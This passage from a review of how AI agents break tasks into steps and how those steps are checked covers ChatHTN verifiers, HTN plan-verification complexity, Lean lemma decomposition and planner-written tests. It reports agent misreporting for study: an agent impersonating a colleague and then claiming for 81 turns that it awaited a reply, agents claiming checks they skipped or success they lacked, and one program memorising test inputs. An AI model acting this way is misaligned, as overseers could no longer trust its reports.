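They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers to six questions about the current state becoming right or wrong. So most changes of preference did not come from correcting or forgetting one of those facts. Adding a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct always switched its preference to that choice when it gave its eventual move a probability below 70%. When that probability was 95% or above, the added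 sentence switched the preference in 62.5% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues limit their findings to one deterministic grid world and the methods they used. Probes show that information can be decoded from a model, but they don't show that the model uses it, and the inferred values may not be the model's true ones. Direct edits to the model's internal activity mostly failed to steer its moves, but other edits might succeed.

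A similar gap appears in tool use. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool and whether they then call one. The standard version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly about 43 percentage points more often than the reverse. For the version that reasons before answering, the difference was about 2 points.

In longer tasks, it is harder to tell whether an agent lacked a fact or failed to use it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with an ideal player who sees hidden facts does not separate these two failures. The ideal player should have only the information the agent had.

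Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 failed runs. In 72% of the runs, the agents received a message or observation that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These rates have the same weakness as the 85% mismatch figure because a language model did the annotation and the sample has no successful runs.

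They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user would have seen a reasonable step in progress, although the agent had never asked Alex.

### When departing from the plan is right

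An agent often has good reason to change course after a new observation, although these explanations all treat a departure as a fault. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) does not count a departure from its reference path as a logic error if the alternative is feasible and meets the task's constraints.

Some plans are partly guesswork, and an agent has to abandon them when a guess is wrong. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for a coin in a nine-room building without a map. Some planned a full route by guessing how the rooms connected, and replanned when a move failed because there was no door where they had guessed one. Others planned only as far as they had seen. Both approaches solved similar numbers of problems. Guessing led to more failed moves, but with reliable statistics about the layout it took around 40% fewer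 calls to the model.

Runs can also succeed when the executor departs from the plan. When GPT-5.6-sol served as both planner and executor in Li and colleagues' puzzles and received text descriptions, the executor pursued only 59.3% of the planner's subgoals, yet 85.7% of runs succeeded. The planner and executor disagreed about the state at only 2.5% of handoffs, so such disagreements cannot explain most of the departures. Some departures may have improved on the planner's instructions, but the adherence score doesn't distinguish these from lucky mistakes.

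The objection is right about control, but a plan the agent has departed from still doesn't explain what the agent did. If the export hangs and the agent sensibly switches to method B, which stops the service, a user who sees "upload the copy" marked "Done" will wrongly think there is a copy at another site. So the agent has to replace method A's sub-steps in the displayed plan with method B's, and add a step to restart the service before the nightly report.

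Agents do not reliably make such revisions. Li and colleagues also gave executors subgoals that were impossible from the current position. GPT-5.6-sol handed control back to the planner in only 0.4% of cases, so the planner would usually have had no reason to revise the subgoal. The model handed back control in 94.5% of cases when the relevant facts were added to its instructions. Noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but no response removed the underlying error.

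Agents also depart from their plans without having observed anything new. Jia and colleagues describe agents that plan to verify their data, skip to the final answer, and then claim to have verified the data.

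## How can a decomposition be checked against a formal model?

An agent's claim that it verified something is weak evidence, but a separate program can do the checking if someone has formally specified what each high-level step should achieve and what each action changes. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes a planner of the same name that combines such a program with a language model. The planner decomposes tasks with stored methods where it can, queries ChatGPT for a decomposition where it cannot, and tests every decomposition before relying on it.

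Each compound task in ChatHTN has declared preconditions and effects, which standard HTN planning does not require. These specify for ChatGPT what the task is meant to achieve, and the planner can test them.

### How ChatHTN tests a decomposition

The planner keeps track of the current state, the remaining tasks and the plan so far. It always works on the first remaining task:

1. If the task is primitive and its preconditions hold, the planner updates the state and adds the action to the plan. If they do not hold, this branch of the search fails.
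2. If the task is compound, the planner tries each stored method that applies in the current state. It replaces the task with the method's sub-tasks, followed by a verifier task.
3. If no method leads to a plan, the planner asks ChatGPT. The first prompt contains the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a breakdown. A second prompt asks ChatGPT to rewrite its answer using only the exact names of those actions. The planner puts the resulting actions at the front of the list, again followed by a verifier task.

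A verifier task is a primitive task that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the declared effects of the parent task. As with any other primitive task, the planner can apply it only in a state where its preconditions hold, so the plan can continue only if the parent's declared effects have been achieved.

In the paper's main example, a package has to travel to another city. A stored method splits the job into a truck journey to the local airport, a flight, and a second truck journey. The planner has no method for the flight, whose declared effect is that the package is at the second airport, so it asks ChatGPT. A correct answer would load the package, fly the plane and unload the package:

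| After this action | Package | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | at airport 1 | at airport 1 |
| Load | in the plane | at airport 1 |
| Fly | in the plane | at airport 2 |
| Unload | at airport 2 | at airport 2 |

The verifier then finds the package at airport 2, and the planner moves on to the second truck journey. If ChatGPT had answered only "load, fly", both actions would have been executable, but the verifier would have failed because the package would still have been in the plane.

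In this case the mistake would also have shown up at the second truck, which cannot load a package that is still in the plane. But if the delivery ended at airport 2, no later action would depend on the package being there. A standard HTN planner with "load, fly" as a stored method would accept the two-action plan.

ChatGPT might also answer "fly, load, unload". Loading would fail because the plane had already left, and the ordinary precondition check would catch this. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) consider it more problematic when a decomposition runs but doesn't achieve the task's effects. Verifier tasks are meant to catch this second kind of error.

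### What the soundness guarantee covers

ChatHTN is sound, meaning any plan it returns achieves the tasks it was given. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count a list of tasks as achieved if the first task's effects hold after its actions have run and the remaining tasks are achieved from that state.

A bad decomposition from ChatGPT may prevent the planner from finding a plan, but it cannot make the planner return a wrong one. The planner adds an action only when the action's preconditions hold, so the plan is executable. It finishes a compound task only after a verifier confirms that the task's effects are true. The verifier does not change the state, so the effects already hold when the task's actions end, and the next task starts from that same state. The planner applies these checks to every decomposition, whatever its source.

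This guarantee is stronger than the legality criteria that Bercher and colleagues studied, because it requires all of a task's declared effects to hold in the same state. In the earlier "secure the data" example, every method is legal even though freeing disk space deletes the new copy. The verifier for that task would find no copy and reject the plan. The verifier works much like the dummy step that Young and colleagues placed at the end of each decomposition in 1994.

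The guarantee still covers only the declared effects. If the only declared effect of "back up the database" is that a copy exists, method B passes even though it leaves the service stopped. A copy from last week would also satisfy the verifier. Xu and Muñoz-Avila give every task a "termination method" that does nothing when the task's effects already hold, so the planner could complete the backup step without making a new copy. Each verifier also runs only once. If backing up and freeing disk space were separate tasks with no parent, freeing disk space could delete the copy after the backup's verifier had run, and both tasks would still pass.

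### Why ChatHTN can miss a plan

ChatHTN is not a complete planner, meaning that it can fail to find a plan when one exists. This is partly because, like planners such as SHOP, it may follow one method into an infinite loop when another would have worked. ChatGPT's decompositions sometimes caused loops too, so the program records each combination of state and task and abandons a branch if a combination recurs on it.

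ChatGPT may also fail to give a correct decomposition. Its answers to the same prompt varied even at the setting that reduces randomness, so ChatHTN could fail on a problem in one run and solve it in the next. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues therefore allowed up to five attempts per test.

The study tested GPT-4-turbo on one representative problem in each of three domains: package delivery, a household robot that cleans and tidies rooms, and a drone that searches for survivors. Each test removed either one method or all the methods for one task, to see whether the model could supply what was missing.

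| Test | Package delivery | Household robot | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods available | solved, no queries | solved, no queries | solved, no queries |
| Problem made unsolvable | no plan, 4 queries | no plan, 3 queries | no plan, 4 queries |
| All methods for the top-level task removed | solved on attempt 4 | solved on attempt 1 | solved on attempt 2 |
| Most attempts needed in any solvable test | 5 | 1 | 2 |

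ChatGPT also proposed actions for the unsolvable problems, and the planner rejected them. The tests used only one problem per domain, so they show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how often it would succeed.

### Correct methods can fail in new company

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues expected to need verifiers for ChatGPT's decompositions, but were surprised to need them for hand-written methods too. Without ChatGPT, the hand-written methods always produced correct plans. When the planner also used ChatGPT's decompositions, the plans sometimes failed to achieve their tasks, even when most decompositions came from the hand-written methods. Muñoz-Avila had seen something similar in 2008 with methods that a program learned from examples. Methods learned from a single example worked together, but those learned from several interacted in unexpected ways.

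The "secure the data" example suggests how this can happen. Suppose every hand-written method for freeing disk space deletes only temporary files. Backing up and then freeing space always leaves a copy, so the method for "secure the data" is correct. If a language model then adds a way of freeing space that deletes the largest files, the method for "secure the data" is no longer correct, although nobody has changed it. It depended on the sub-step deleting only temporary files, which the sub-step's declared effects never stated. An agent that invents its sub-steps as it goes can break a sound high-level plan in the same way, so each level needs its own check.

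### Learning methods from checked decompositions

Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended the planner so that it turns each verified answer from ChatGPT into a reusable method. To find the method's preconditions, it works backwards from the task's effects, one action at a time:

facts needed before an action = (facts needed after it − facts it adds) ∪ its preconditions

For the flight, the package must end up at airport 2, so before unloading, the package must be in the plane and the plane at airport 2. Before flying, the package must be in the plane and the plane at airport 1, and before loading, both must be at airport 1. The program then replaces the particular package, plane and airports with variables, so the learned method applies to any package at the same airport as a plane. The planner still adds a verifier whenever it uses the method.

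In tests on ten random problems in each of two domains, the planner made fewer queries with learning than without it and solved at least as many problems. Its success rate was low when the missing method belonged to the top-level task, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan. The learned methods were also flat lists of actions, so a method learned from a two-survivor rescue worked only when there were two survivors.

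The next version, ChatHTN+, also lets the model propose compound sub-tasks. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) reports that the model sometimes proposed decompositions that were "locally valid but globally flawed". Method B has this flaw when the nightly report comes next, because it passes the verifier for the backup but leaves the report unable to run. The planner then has to undo its choices one by one, often prompting the model again each time. When it started without any methods, ChatHTN+ exceeded its limit of 30 prompts on the medium and large problems in two of four domains.

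One of those two domains, Mystery, has the same logic as the package-delivery domain but uses random words for everything. ChatHTN+ could solve the package-delivery domain, so the model's proposals seem to depend on familiar vocabulary, whereas the planner's checks work the same way whatever the names are.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila improved the results by having the model solve tiny problems first. For each problem, the model lists its actions and matches them to the intermediate tasks they carried out. The planner then practises on those tasks, starting with the simplest. Before practice begins, a program checks that the actions are executable and achieve the top-level task, but it does not check the matching. A matching error does little harm here, because the planner solves each practice task again with its own checks. If an interface showed the matching to a user as an explanation, nothing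 would catch the error.

### Could these actions have come from this plan?

HTN plan verification sounds like the same kind of check but answers a different question. As *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) defines it, the question is whether one can decompose and order the given tasks so that they match a given executable sequence of actions. The effects of compound tasks play no part. The two checks can disagree about the backup step:

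| Actions | Could a stored method have produced them? | Does a verifier for copy_exists pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Export the database, upload the copy | yes, method A | yes |
| Export the database | no | yes |
| List old backups, write a log entry | yes, if someone has stored this as a method | no, if there was no copy before |

Plan verification can check whether a plan still follows the rules after a person edits it, or whether solutions entered in a competition are valid. It could also test whether an agent's log is consistent with the decompositions the agent was allowed to use.

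*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that checking whether a sequence of actions can be produced by decomposing a high-level task is NP-complete, even when the sequence is known to be executable. The paper also shows that a valid decomposition never has to be very long, and that a computer can check one quickly if it comes with a record of which action carries out which sub-step. The difficulty is finding the decomposition, but even when it is given, matching its sub-steps to the actions of a partly ordered plan is NP-complete, because several actions can have the same name.

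The proof for action sequences encodes vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. The problem is to choose at most k points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. In a small example, k is 1 and the network has three points, a, b and c, with one line from a to b and another from b to c. Each point becomes an action with no preconditions or effects. Each line becomes a compound task with two methods, one for the action at each end. The proof also adds two "not chosen" tasks that each produce two copies of any one action.

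These four tasks could have produced the sequence a, a, b, b, c, c only if one "not chosen" task produces both copies of a, the other produces both copies of c, and each line task produces one b. This makes b the point to choose. If a "not chosen" task used both copies of b, the other would use both copies of a or c, and one line task would have no action left to produce. Explaining the sequence therefore amounts to solving the puzzle. Larger networks need some extra filler tasks, but the same reasoning applies.

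Verifying a decomposition is much easier when every method puts its sub-tasks in a fixed order, because it then resembles checking whether a sentence fits a grammar, which takes only polynomial time. Planning models usually describe tasks with variables, such as "any package", and most verifiers first expand these into every specific case. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, show that verification is harder still if the variables are left in. It is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one sub-task, and EXPTIME-complete if methods can be empty.

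These are worst cases, and practical tools can handle many real ones. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017), in *This Is a Solution! (. . . but Is It though?)*, built the first HTN plan verifier by translating the question of whether a plan is valid into a large logical formula for a standard solver. It handled most of their test cases in under 100 seconds and the hardest in up to 1,123 seconds. An agent's software could avoid much of the search by recording, as each action runs, which sub-step it belongs to.

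### True when checked, false when needed

A method can have its own preconditions, such as the requirement that the rescue boat has not yet explored any of the coast. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) shows that planners differ in when they require such a condition to hold.

In Oates's example, a robot has to ship an order and also carry out maintenance on its loading bay, in either order or with the steps mixed together. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. The shipping method loads and dispatches the order, and requires the bay to be open. HDDL, the common input language for HTN planners, treats this requirement as a separate checking action that comes some time before the method's other actions. The following plan is therefore valid:

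check that the bay is open → close the bay → load → dispatch → reopen the bay

The robot ships the order through a closed bay. SHOP2, a successor to SHOP, is stricter and requires the condition to hold immediately before the method's first action. In a slightly larger version of the example, five actions can run in 30 orders. HDDL's rule accepts all 30, and SHOP2's accepts 19.

The two rules give the same result when all steps have a fixed order, because no unrelated action can come between the check and the first action. Behnke and colleagues left method preconditions out of their 2017 verifier, reasoning that a checking action could replace them. Oates points out that this replacement changes which plans are valid when steps from different tasks can be interleaved.

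Oates also shows how to express the stricter rule for planners that do not support method preconditions, which had been an open problem since the design of HDDL. The checking action sets a lock that prevents any unrelated action from running until the method's first action releases it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof that this gives exactly the right set of plans.

Even the stricter rule protects only the first action. The robot could load the order while the bay is open, close the bay and then dispatch the order, unless "dispatch" has its own precondition that the bay is open. ChatHTN avoids these timing problems because it completes its tasks one after another. When agents work in parallel, one might confirm that the database service is running, and another might stop it before the first begins its export.

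### Theorems and lemmas

In formal mathematics, a program such as Lean can check exactly whether a high-level step follows from its parts. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but it allows placeholders, written "sorry", for parts that nobody has proved yet. A language model can therefore split a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from them before anyone proves them.

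Suppose the theorem is that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. A model might propose two lemmas, one for even n and one for odd n. Every whole number is even or odd, so the lemmas together prove the theorem. If the model proposed only the first lemma, Lean would reject the decomposition because it wouldn't cover odd n.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to create training data, building on earlier systems such as *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023). A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, sketched a proof in ordinary language and wrote it in Lean as a series of intermediate statements with placeholders for their proofs. A much smaller model then tried to prove each statement, using the earlier ones as assumptions. When it had proved them all, a program combined the results into a complete proof.

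During later training, the new model's finished proofs often departed from the lemmas it had planned. Those proofs could still be valid, because Lean checks the proof but not whether it follows the plan. Ren and colleagues rewarded the model early in training for including every planned lemma, and found that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. A stated plan may therefore not describe how the model reached its result, even when a program can check that result perfectly.

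*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to proofs that computer programs meet their specifications. The system accepts a decomposition only if Lean confirms that the lemmas together imply the goal, in a proof that uses every lemma. Lemmas can pass this check and still be false. For example, "n(n + 1) is always divisible by 4" implies that n(n + 1) is always even, but the lemma is false for n = 1. The system therefore also tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the decomposition if it finds a counterexample.

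Passing both tests is not enough to make a decomposition useful, since a model could offer the original goal as its only lemma. Goedel-Code-Prover therefore scores each decomposition:

score = validity × max(1 − combined size of the lemmas / size of the goal, 0)

Validity is 1 if the decomposition passes both tests and 0 otherwise. The size of a statement is the number of logical and program operators in it, and the lemmas' sizes are combined into one number close to the size of the largest lemma. A decomposition that repeats the goal scores 0. In one example, a goal of size 18 splits into lemmas of sizes 7 and 8.

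The system proved 62.0% of 427 verification tasks, 2.6 times as many as the best system it was compared with, although the systems used different amounts of computing. A valid decomposition can still leave a lemma that the model cannot prove, or a false lemma that tests on random inputs did not catch. In either case, Lean never accepts the complete proof.

Lemmas are easier to check than plans because proving one lemma cannot make another false, whereas a plan step such as stopping a database can undo what an earlier step relied on. Proving a lemma also has no side effects that the theorem could omit, and the lemmas can be proved in any order as long as the argument is not circular. A planner has to track the state through every action to get a comparable guarantee.

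### When the formal statement is not what the user meant

A prover can also go wrong by proving a slightly different theorem from the one it was given. Lean would accept that proof, so some systems compare the two statements separately. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a reviewing model checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof contains no placeholders. *DreamProver* (2026) instructs its model not to alter a conclusion when it turns a placeholder into a separate theorem.

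These precautions rely on the original formal statement being right. Li and colleagues start with a program and specification already written in Lean, and leave translation from ordinary language outside their scope. Translation can cause errors. Ren and colleagues revised three formal statements in a standard benchmark of competition problems, starting from a version that another team had already revised.

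Declared effects in planning have the same weakness. In ChatHTN's household domain, the house counts as clean if every room in it is clean. A user who asks for a clean house may also care about the porch, or about whether the robot pushed everything into a cupboard, but the verifier checks neither. A verifier for copy_exists can confirm that a backup file exists without showing that anyone could restore the database from it.

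Most language-model agents lack formal descriptions of their steps' effects. A model could write these from the user's request, but it might misunderstand "back up the database" in the same way when writing the effects and when choosing the sub-steps. The decomposition would then pass the check without doing what the user asked.

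## What can be checked without a formal model?

Developers who have no formal description of an agent's steps can still check a decomposition in looser ways. A program can filter out sub-steps that could never run. The model can review its own steps or write a test for each one. The agent can also run the decomposition in a safe environment to test whether it completes the whole task.

The table shows which faults each check would catch in a decomposition of "back up the database".

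| Fault | Filter | Self-review | Planner-written tests | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses an export tool that isn't installed | yes | only if the model knows what is installed | yes | yes |
| It only lists last week's backups | no | probably | if a test looks for a new copy | yes |
| It exports two linked tables at different times, so they don't match | no | possibly | only if a test covers the whole backup | if the trial includes restoring the copy |
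| It keeps the copy on site, but the user wanted it off site | no | unlikely | unlikely | if whoever defined success knew this |

Filters and self-review can run before the agent acts. Tests that the planner writes usually run after a sub-step, so they may reveal a problem, such as a stopped service, only once the harm is done.

### Filters for format and feasibility

Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *OSDAG*, describe a system in which a language model divides an instruction among several robots. Each subtask names a robot, an action, an object, a destination and the subtasks that must finish beforehand. A program accepts a subtask only if it meets three conditions:

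- The robot can reach the object.
- The robot can perform the action.
- Every prerequisite refers to a subtask in the plan.

The program also rejects a plan whose prerequisites form a loop, since no subtask in the loop could start. The model then has to write a new plan.

These checks are easy to run, but none of them compares the subtasks with the instruction. A plan that moves only one cup passes even if the instruction is to clear the table. The condition on prerequisites is also weak, because a plan with no prerequisites satisfies it. When Canh and colleagues had the model leave out prerequisites, every trial failed because robots reached for the same object or acted in the wrong order.

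In one task, a robot had to open a drawer before putting anything in it, although the instruction didn't mention this. The system planned the task correctly in eight of ten trials. The filter doesn't explain these correct plans, because "place the cup in the drawer" meets all three conditions even when the drawer is shut. The model had to infer from the room description in its prompt that the drawer needed to be opened first.

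General checks have the same weakness in software. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get published research software running. It applies a generic check, then one written for the task. In 99 of 181 failed runs, the software passed the generic check and seemed to work, but didn't produce the required results.

### Asking the model to review its own steps

*CAPER* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to plan laboratory procedures for a robot. The model states the goal, lists what must be in place, and breaks the task into operations. It then checks the plan for contradictions, redundancies, omissions, and steps in an impossible order, such as measuring a substance before making it. It revises the plan until it finds no more problems.

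Experts judged the decompositions with and without the review. The table gives percentages for the three harder tasks.

| Task | Correct, with review | Correct, without | Logical errors, with review | Logical errors, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 74.4 | 22.4 | 25.6 | 30.4 |
| Mix | 73.2 | 13.2 | 26.8 | 86.8 |
| Crystallise | 76.0 | 30.4 | 14.0 | 69.2 |

The review seems to help a lot, but about a quarter of the pouring and mixing plans still contained a logical error. One such error was a plan to pour the contents out of a solid block.

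The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the review, because removing other parts of the prompt sometimes hurt about as much. On a simple task of picking up and placing objects, the share of correct plans fell from 100% to 41.2% without the review, and to 44.0% without the instruction to state the goal. Some of the loss may therefore come from disrupting a working prompt, whichever part is removed.

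A model reviewing its own plan has no more information than when it wrote the plan. Rereading can reveal that two steps contradict each other, but not that an export tool is missing. Even after running tests, an agent may misattribute the problems it finds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that an agent using the model Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and all 35 reports stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something else, such as a defect in its own test. The agent's checking gave the user no warning in these runs, but the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such reports are wrong.

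### Tests written by the planner

A planner can write specific tests for each subtask before anyone starts work on it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriMAP, a system in which the planner (GPT-4.1) attaches "verification functions" to each subtask. Some are short Python programs that check the format or content of the result. Others are criteria in ordinary language, which another model applies. A cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, carries out the subtask, and the result must pass every test. If it fails, GPT-4o mini receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If the result still fails, the planner writes a new plan.

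One of their examples asks for a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the executor gave both values as answers. But x = −2 makes the original equation true for every a, so only x = 2 is correct. A generic verifier, which had only the previous step's result, accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to this subtask and written a test that used it, so the test caught the error and the executor corrected its answer.

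The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "generic check" column shows results for the same planner and executor with a model that checked each result only against the subtask's instruction.

| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Generic check | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about several news articles) | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
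| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP scored about 12 percentage points higher than the generic check on BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads, where the planner wrote many Python tests. It scored only 0.6 points higher on MultiHopRAG, where nearly all the planner's tests were in ordinary language. The tests may not explain the whole gain, because VeriMAP also passes results between subtasks in a stricter format.

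VeriMAP's benefit depends heavily on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, it scored 68.4% on Olympiads, 9.8 points more than o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, while Sonnet 4 alone scored 84.4%. Both are 2025 models.

VeriMAP's tests examine the executor's output. This suits a calculation or a piece of code, but an agent that backs up a database also changes things outside its output. A test that the output contains a plausible file name would pass even if the file didn't exist. The planner would have to write one test that opens the file and another that checks whether the service has stopped.

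### Trying the decomposition out

*Self-driven Grounding* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of testing decompositions by trial. It used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the red key next to the red ball". GPT-3.5 Turbo split each instruction into subgoals and wrote a short program to detect when the agent had achieved each one. The agent then learned to reach the subgoals by trial and error. Peng and colleagues accepted a decomposition only if every subgoal check passed and BabyAI signalled that the task was done.

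That signal matters because the model's own checks could be badly wrong. For "open the green door", one subgoal was to locate the doors and objects in the room, but its check passed if the robot could see anything. Another was to approach the door and open it. The prompt defined status 0 as open, but the model's check tested for status 1, so it would pass while the door was still shut. BabyAI would not have signalled success, so the trial would have exposed the mistake.

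Trials confirmed decompositions of simple instructions but few decompositions of hard ones. A failed trial doesn't prove that the decomposition was bad, since the agent may have run out of its 3,000 permitted steps before learning a subgoal. A successful trial also doesn't prove that every subgoal described the agent's work, because an accepted decomposition could include the check for locating objects, which gave the agent almost no information.

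Outside a game, there is often no safe place to experiment and no reliable signal of success. To test a backup, someone would have to provide a copy of the database and decide what counts as a successful restoration. The test would also cover only one starting state.

### Every part can pass while the whole fails

Suppose "back up the database" has two sub-steps, exporting the customer table and exporting the order table. After each export, a test checks that the file has as many rows as the table. The agent exports 100 customers, and the test passes. A new customer then signs up and places an order. The agent exports 501 orders, including the new one, and that test passes too. The backup contains the new order but not the customer who placed it, so restoring it will fail in a database that requires every order to have a customer.

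Each test gave the correct result for its own file. But passing every subtask test shows that the parent step succeeded only if the tested results all still hold at the end and together imply the parent's result. Lean can prove such an implication for lemmas, but nobody has proved it for these tests. The same problem arises when a planner omits a sub-step, because it won't write a test for that sub-step either.

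The agent can fix this by also testing the parent step after its last sub-step, much as ChatHTN does with its verifier tasks. In this example, it could check the backup by restoring it to a spare server.

VeriMAP's error rates suggest that subtask tests can miss most wrong answers. On Olympiads, its checks accepted a wrong answer in 55.4% of tasks and rejected a correct one in 1.0%. (These appear to be shares of all tasks, since the generic check's rate of 71.62% on BigCodeBench-Hard exactly matches its share of wrong answers.) VeriMAP got 58.8% of the Olympiads problems wrong, so about 94% of its wrong answers passed the checks. Some probably passed because an individual test was too weak, but the rates don't distinguish these from cases where the parts were correct but failed to combine.

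*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems, separates the two a little better. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a correct plan and correct individual modules for seven tasks, but only five of those tasks succeeded as a whole. Of the 22 tasks where the plan and modules were wrong, three still succeeded because the agent could repair errors that appeared when it ran the complete program. The numbers are small, but they show that judging a task by its plan and individual modules can wrongly predict both success and failure.

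The gap can be much wider in large programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, such as building a database. The agents could run tests of individual features, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, but not the hidden tests, which combined these features in one query. They passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower, although the specification required everything in them. Difficulty combining features doesn't account for the whole gap, because the agents were also working to pass the visible tests, and in one case the program memorised the test inputs.

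In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added checks to individual robot actions. After a grasp or a placement, a program used the robot's sensors to judge whether the action had worked, and it agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Reporting failed actions to the agent didn't change its task success rate, which was 73.3% (44 of 60 runs) with and without the checks. The reports also did little to help the agent recognize when a whole task had failed. It falsely claimed success in 14 of 16 failed runs without the checks and 13 of 16 with them. Only two of 32 automatic retries recovered a failed grasp.

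### When one model writes the steps and the tests

Testing the parent step doesn't help if the test is based on a misunderstanding of the request. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, explain how this happens with code. An agent interprets a specification, then writes both the program and its tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program can pass the tests even though both are wrong.

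In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 incorrect engineering programs that agents had submitted as finished. In 28.5% of them, the program and its tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected test results. The program passed those tests but failed four of five independent checks.

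The agent's tests left out relevant conditions, such as irregular shapes, in 73.1% of the cases, which made this problem more common than shared error. The categories overlap, and the judgments are uncertain, because the three language models that assigned the categories fully agreed on only 104 cases and a fourth model decided the rest. The sample excludes correct programs, so 28.5% is not the chance that any given test shares its program's error.

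*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measures how often two wrong specifications from the same model are wrong in the same way. When the model wrote both in the same formal language, the rate was 25.2% on one set of programming problems and 10.1% on another. When it used two different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Changing the form of a check therefore removes some shared errors, but on the first set most of them remained.

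Separating the checker from the agent that did the work may help more. Sion and April had an agent build three small programs from specifications and write tests for them. They then ran the tests on copies of separate reference programs, each copy containing one of 46 planted faults. The agent's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests from a fresh instance of the same model, which wrote its first tests from the specification before it saw the agent's program, caught 95.4%. Tests from another provider's model caught 85.1%, though that model may have been less capable. The fresh instance did better because its tests were broader, not because it corrected a misreading of the specification. The agent's programs were all correct, but its tests left some of their behaviour unchecked.

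Bai and colleagues examined runs in which a robot agent had falsely claimed success. They showed a fresh judge model only the final camera images, which the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge used the same underlying model as the agent, so the agent's false claims did not arise simply because the model couldn't recognise the failure.

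Hamdi and colleagues also assigned coding and testing to separate agents. The tester wrote its tests from the task description and couldn't read the code. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. It was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the program in a single response. In those single responses, the models couldn't run or revise their code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a separate tester. Across this pairing and its reverse, 16 of the 170 programs that a tester approved were wrong.

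A new model instance checking the plan still reads the same request as the planner, so if "back up the database" doesn't specify where the copy should go, it may make the same assumption. It can help by raising the question instead. In Sion and April's experiment, the verifiers that began with only the specification raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. They still missed some ambiguities, and none raised the question of whether an administrator should have special access.

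### How many bad decompositions get through?

Suppose that 20 of every 100 decompositions are bad, and that a checker wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The share of accepted decompositions that are bad is then

bad ones that pass / (bad ones that pass + good ones that pass)

| Checker | Bad ones that pass | Good ones that pass | Share of accepted ones that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
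| Catches 80% of bad ones | 4 | 72 | about 5% |
| Catches 40% of bad ones | 12 | 72 | about 14% |

The difference between the last two rows could arise because the checker makes some of the same errors as the model that wrote the plan. Suppose the checker normally catches 80% of bad decompositions, but 10 out of 20 bad ones come from a misreading that both models share. If the checker catches none of those 10 and eight of the others, it catches 40% overall.

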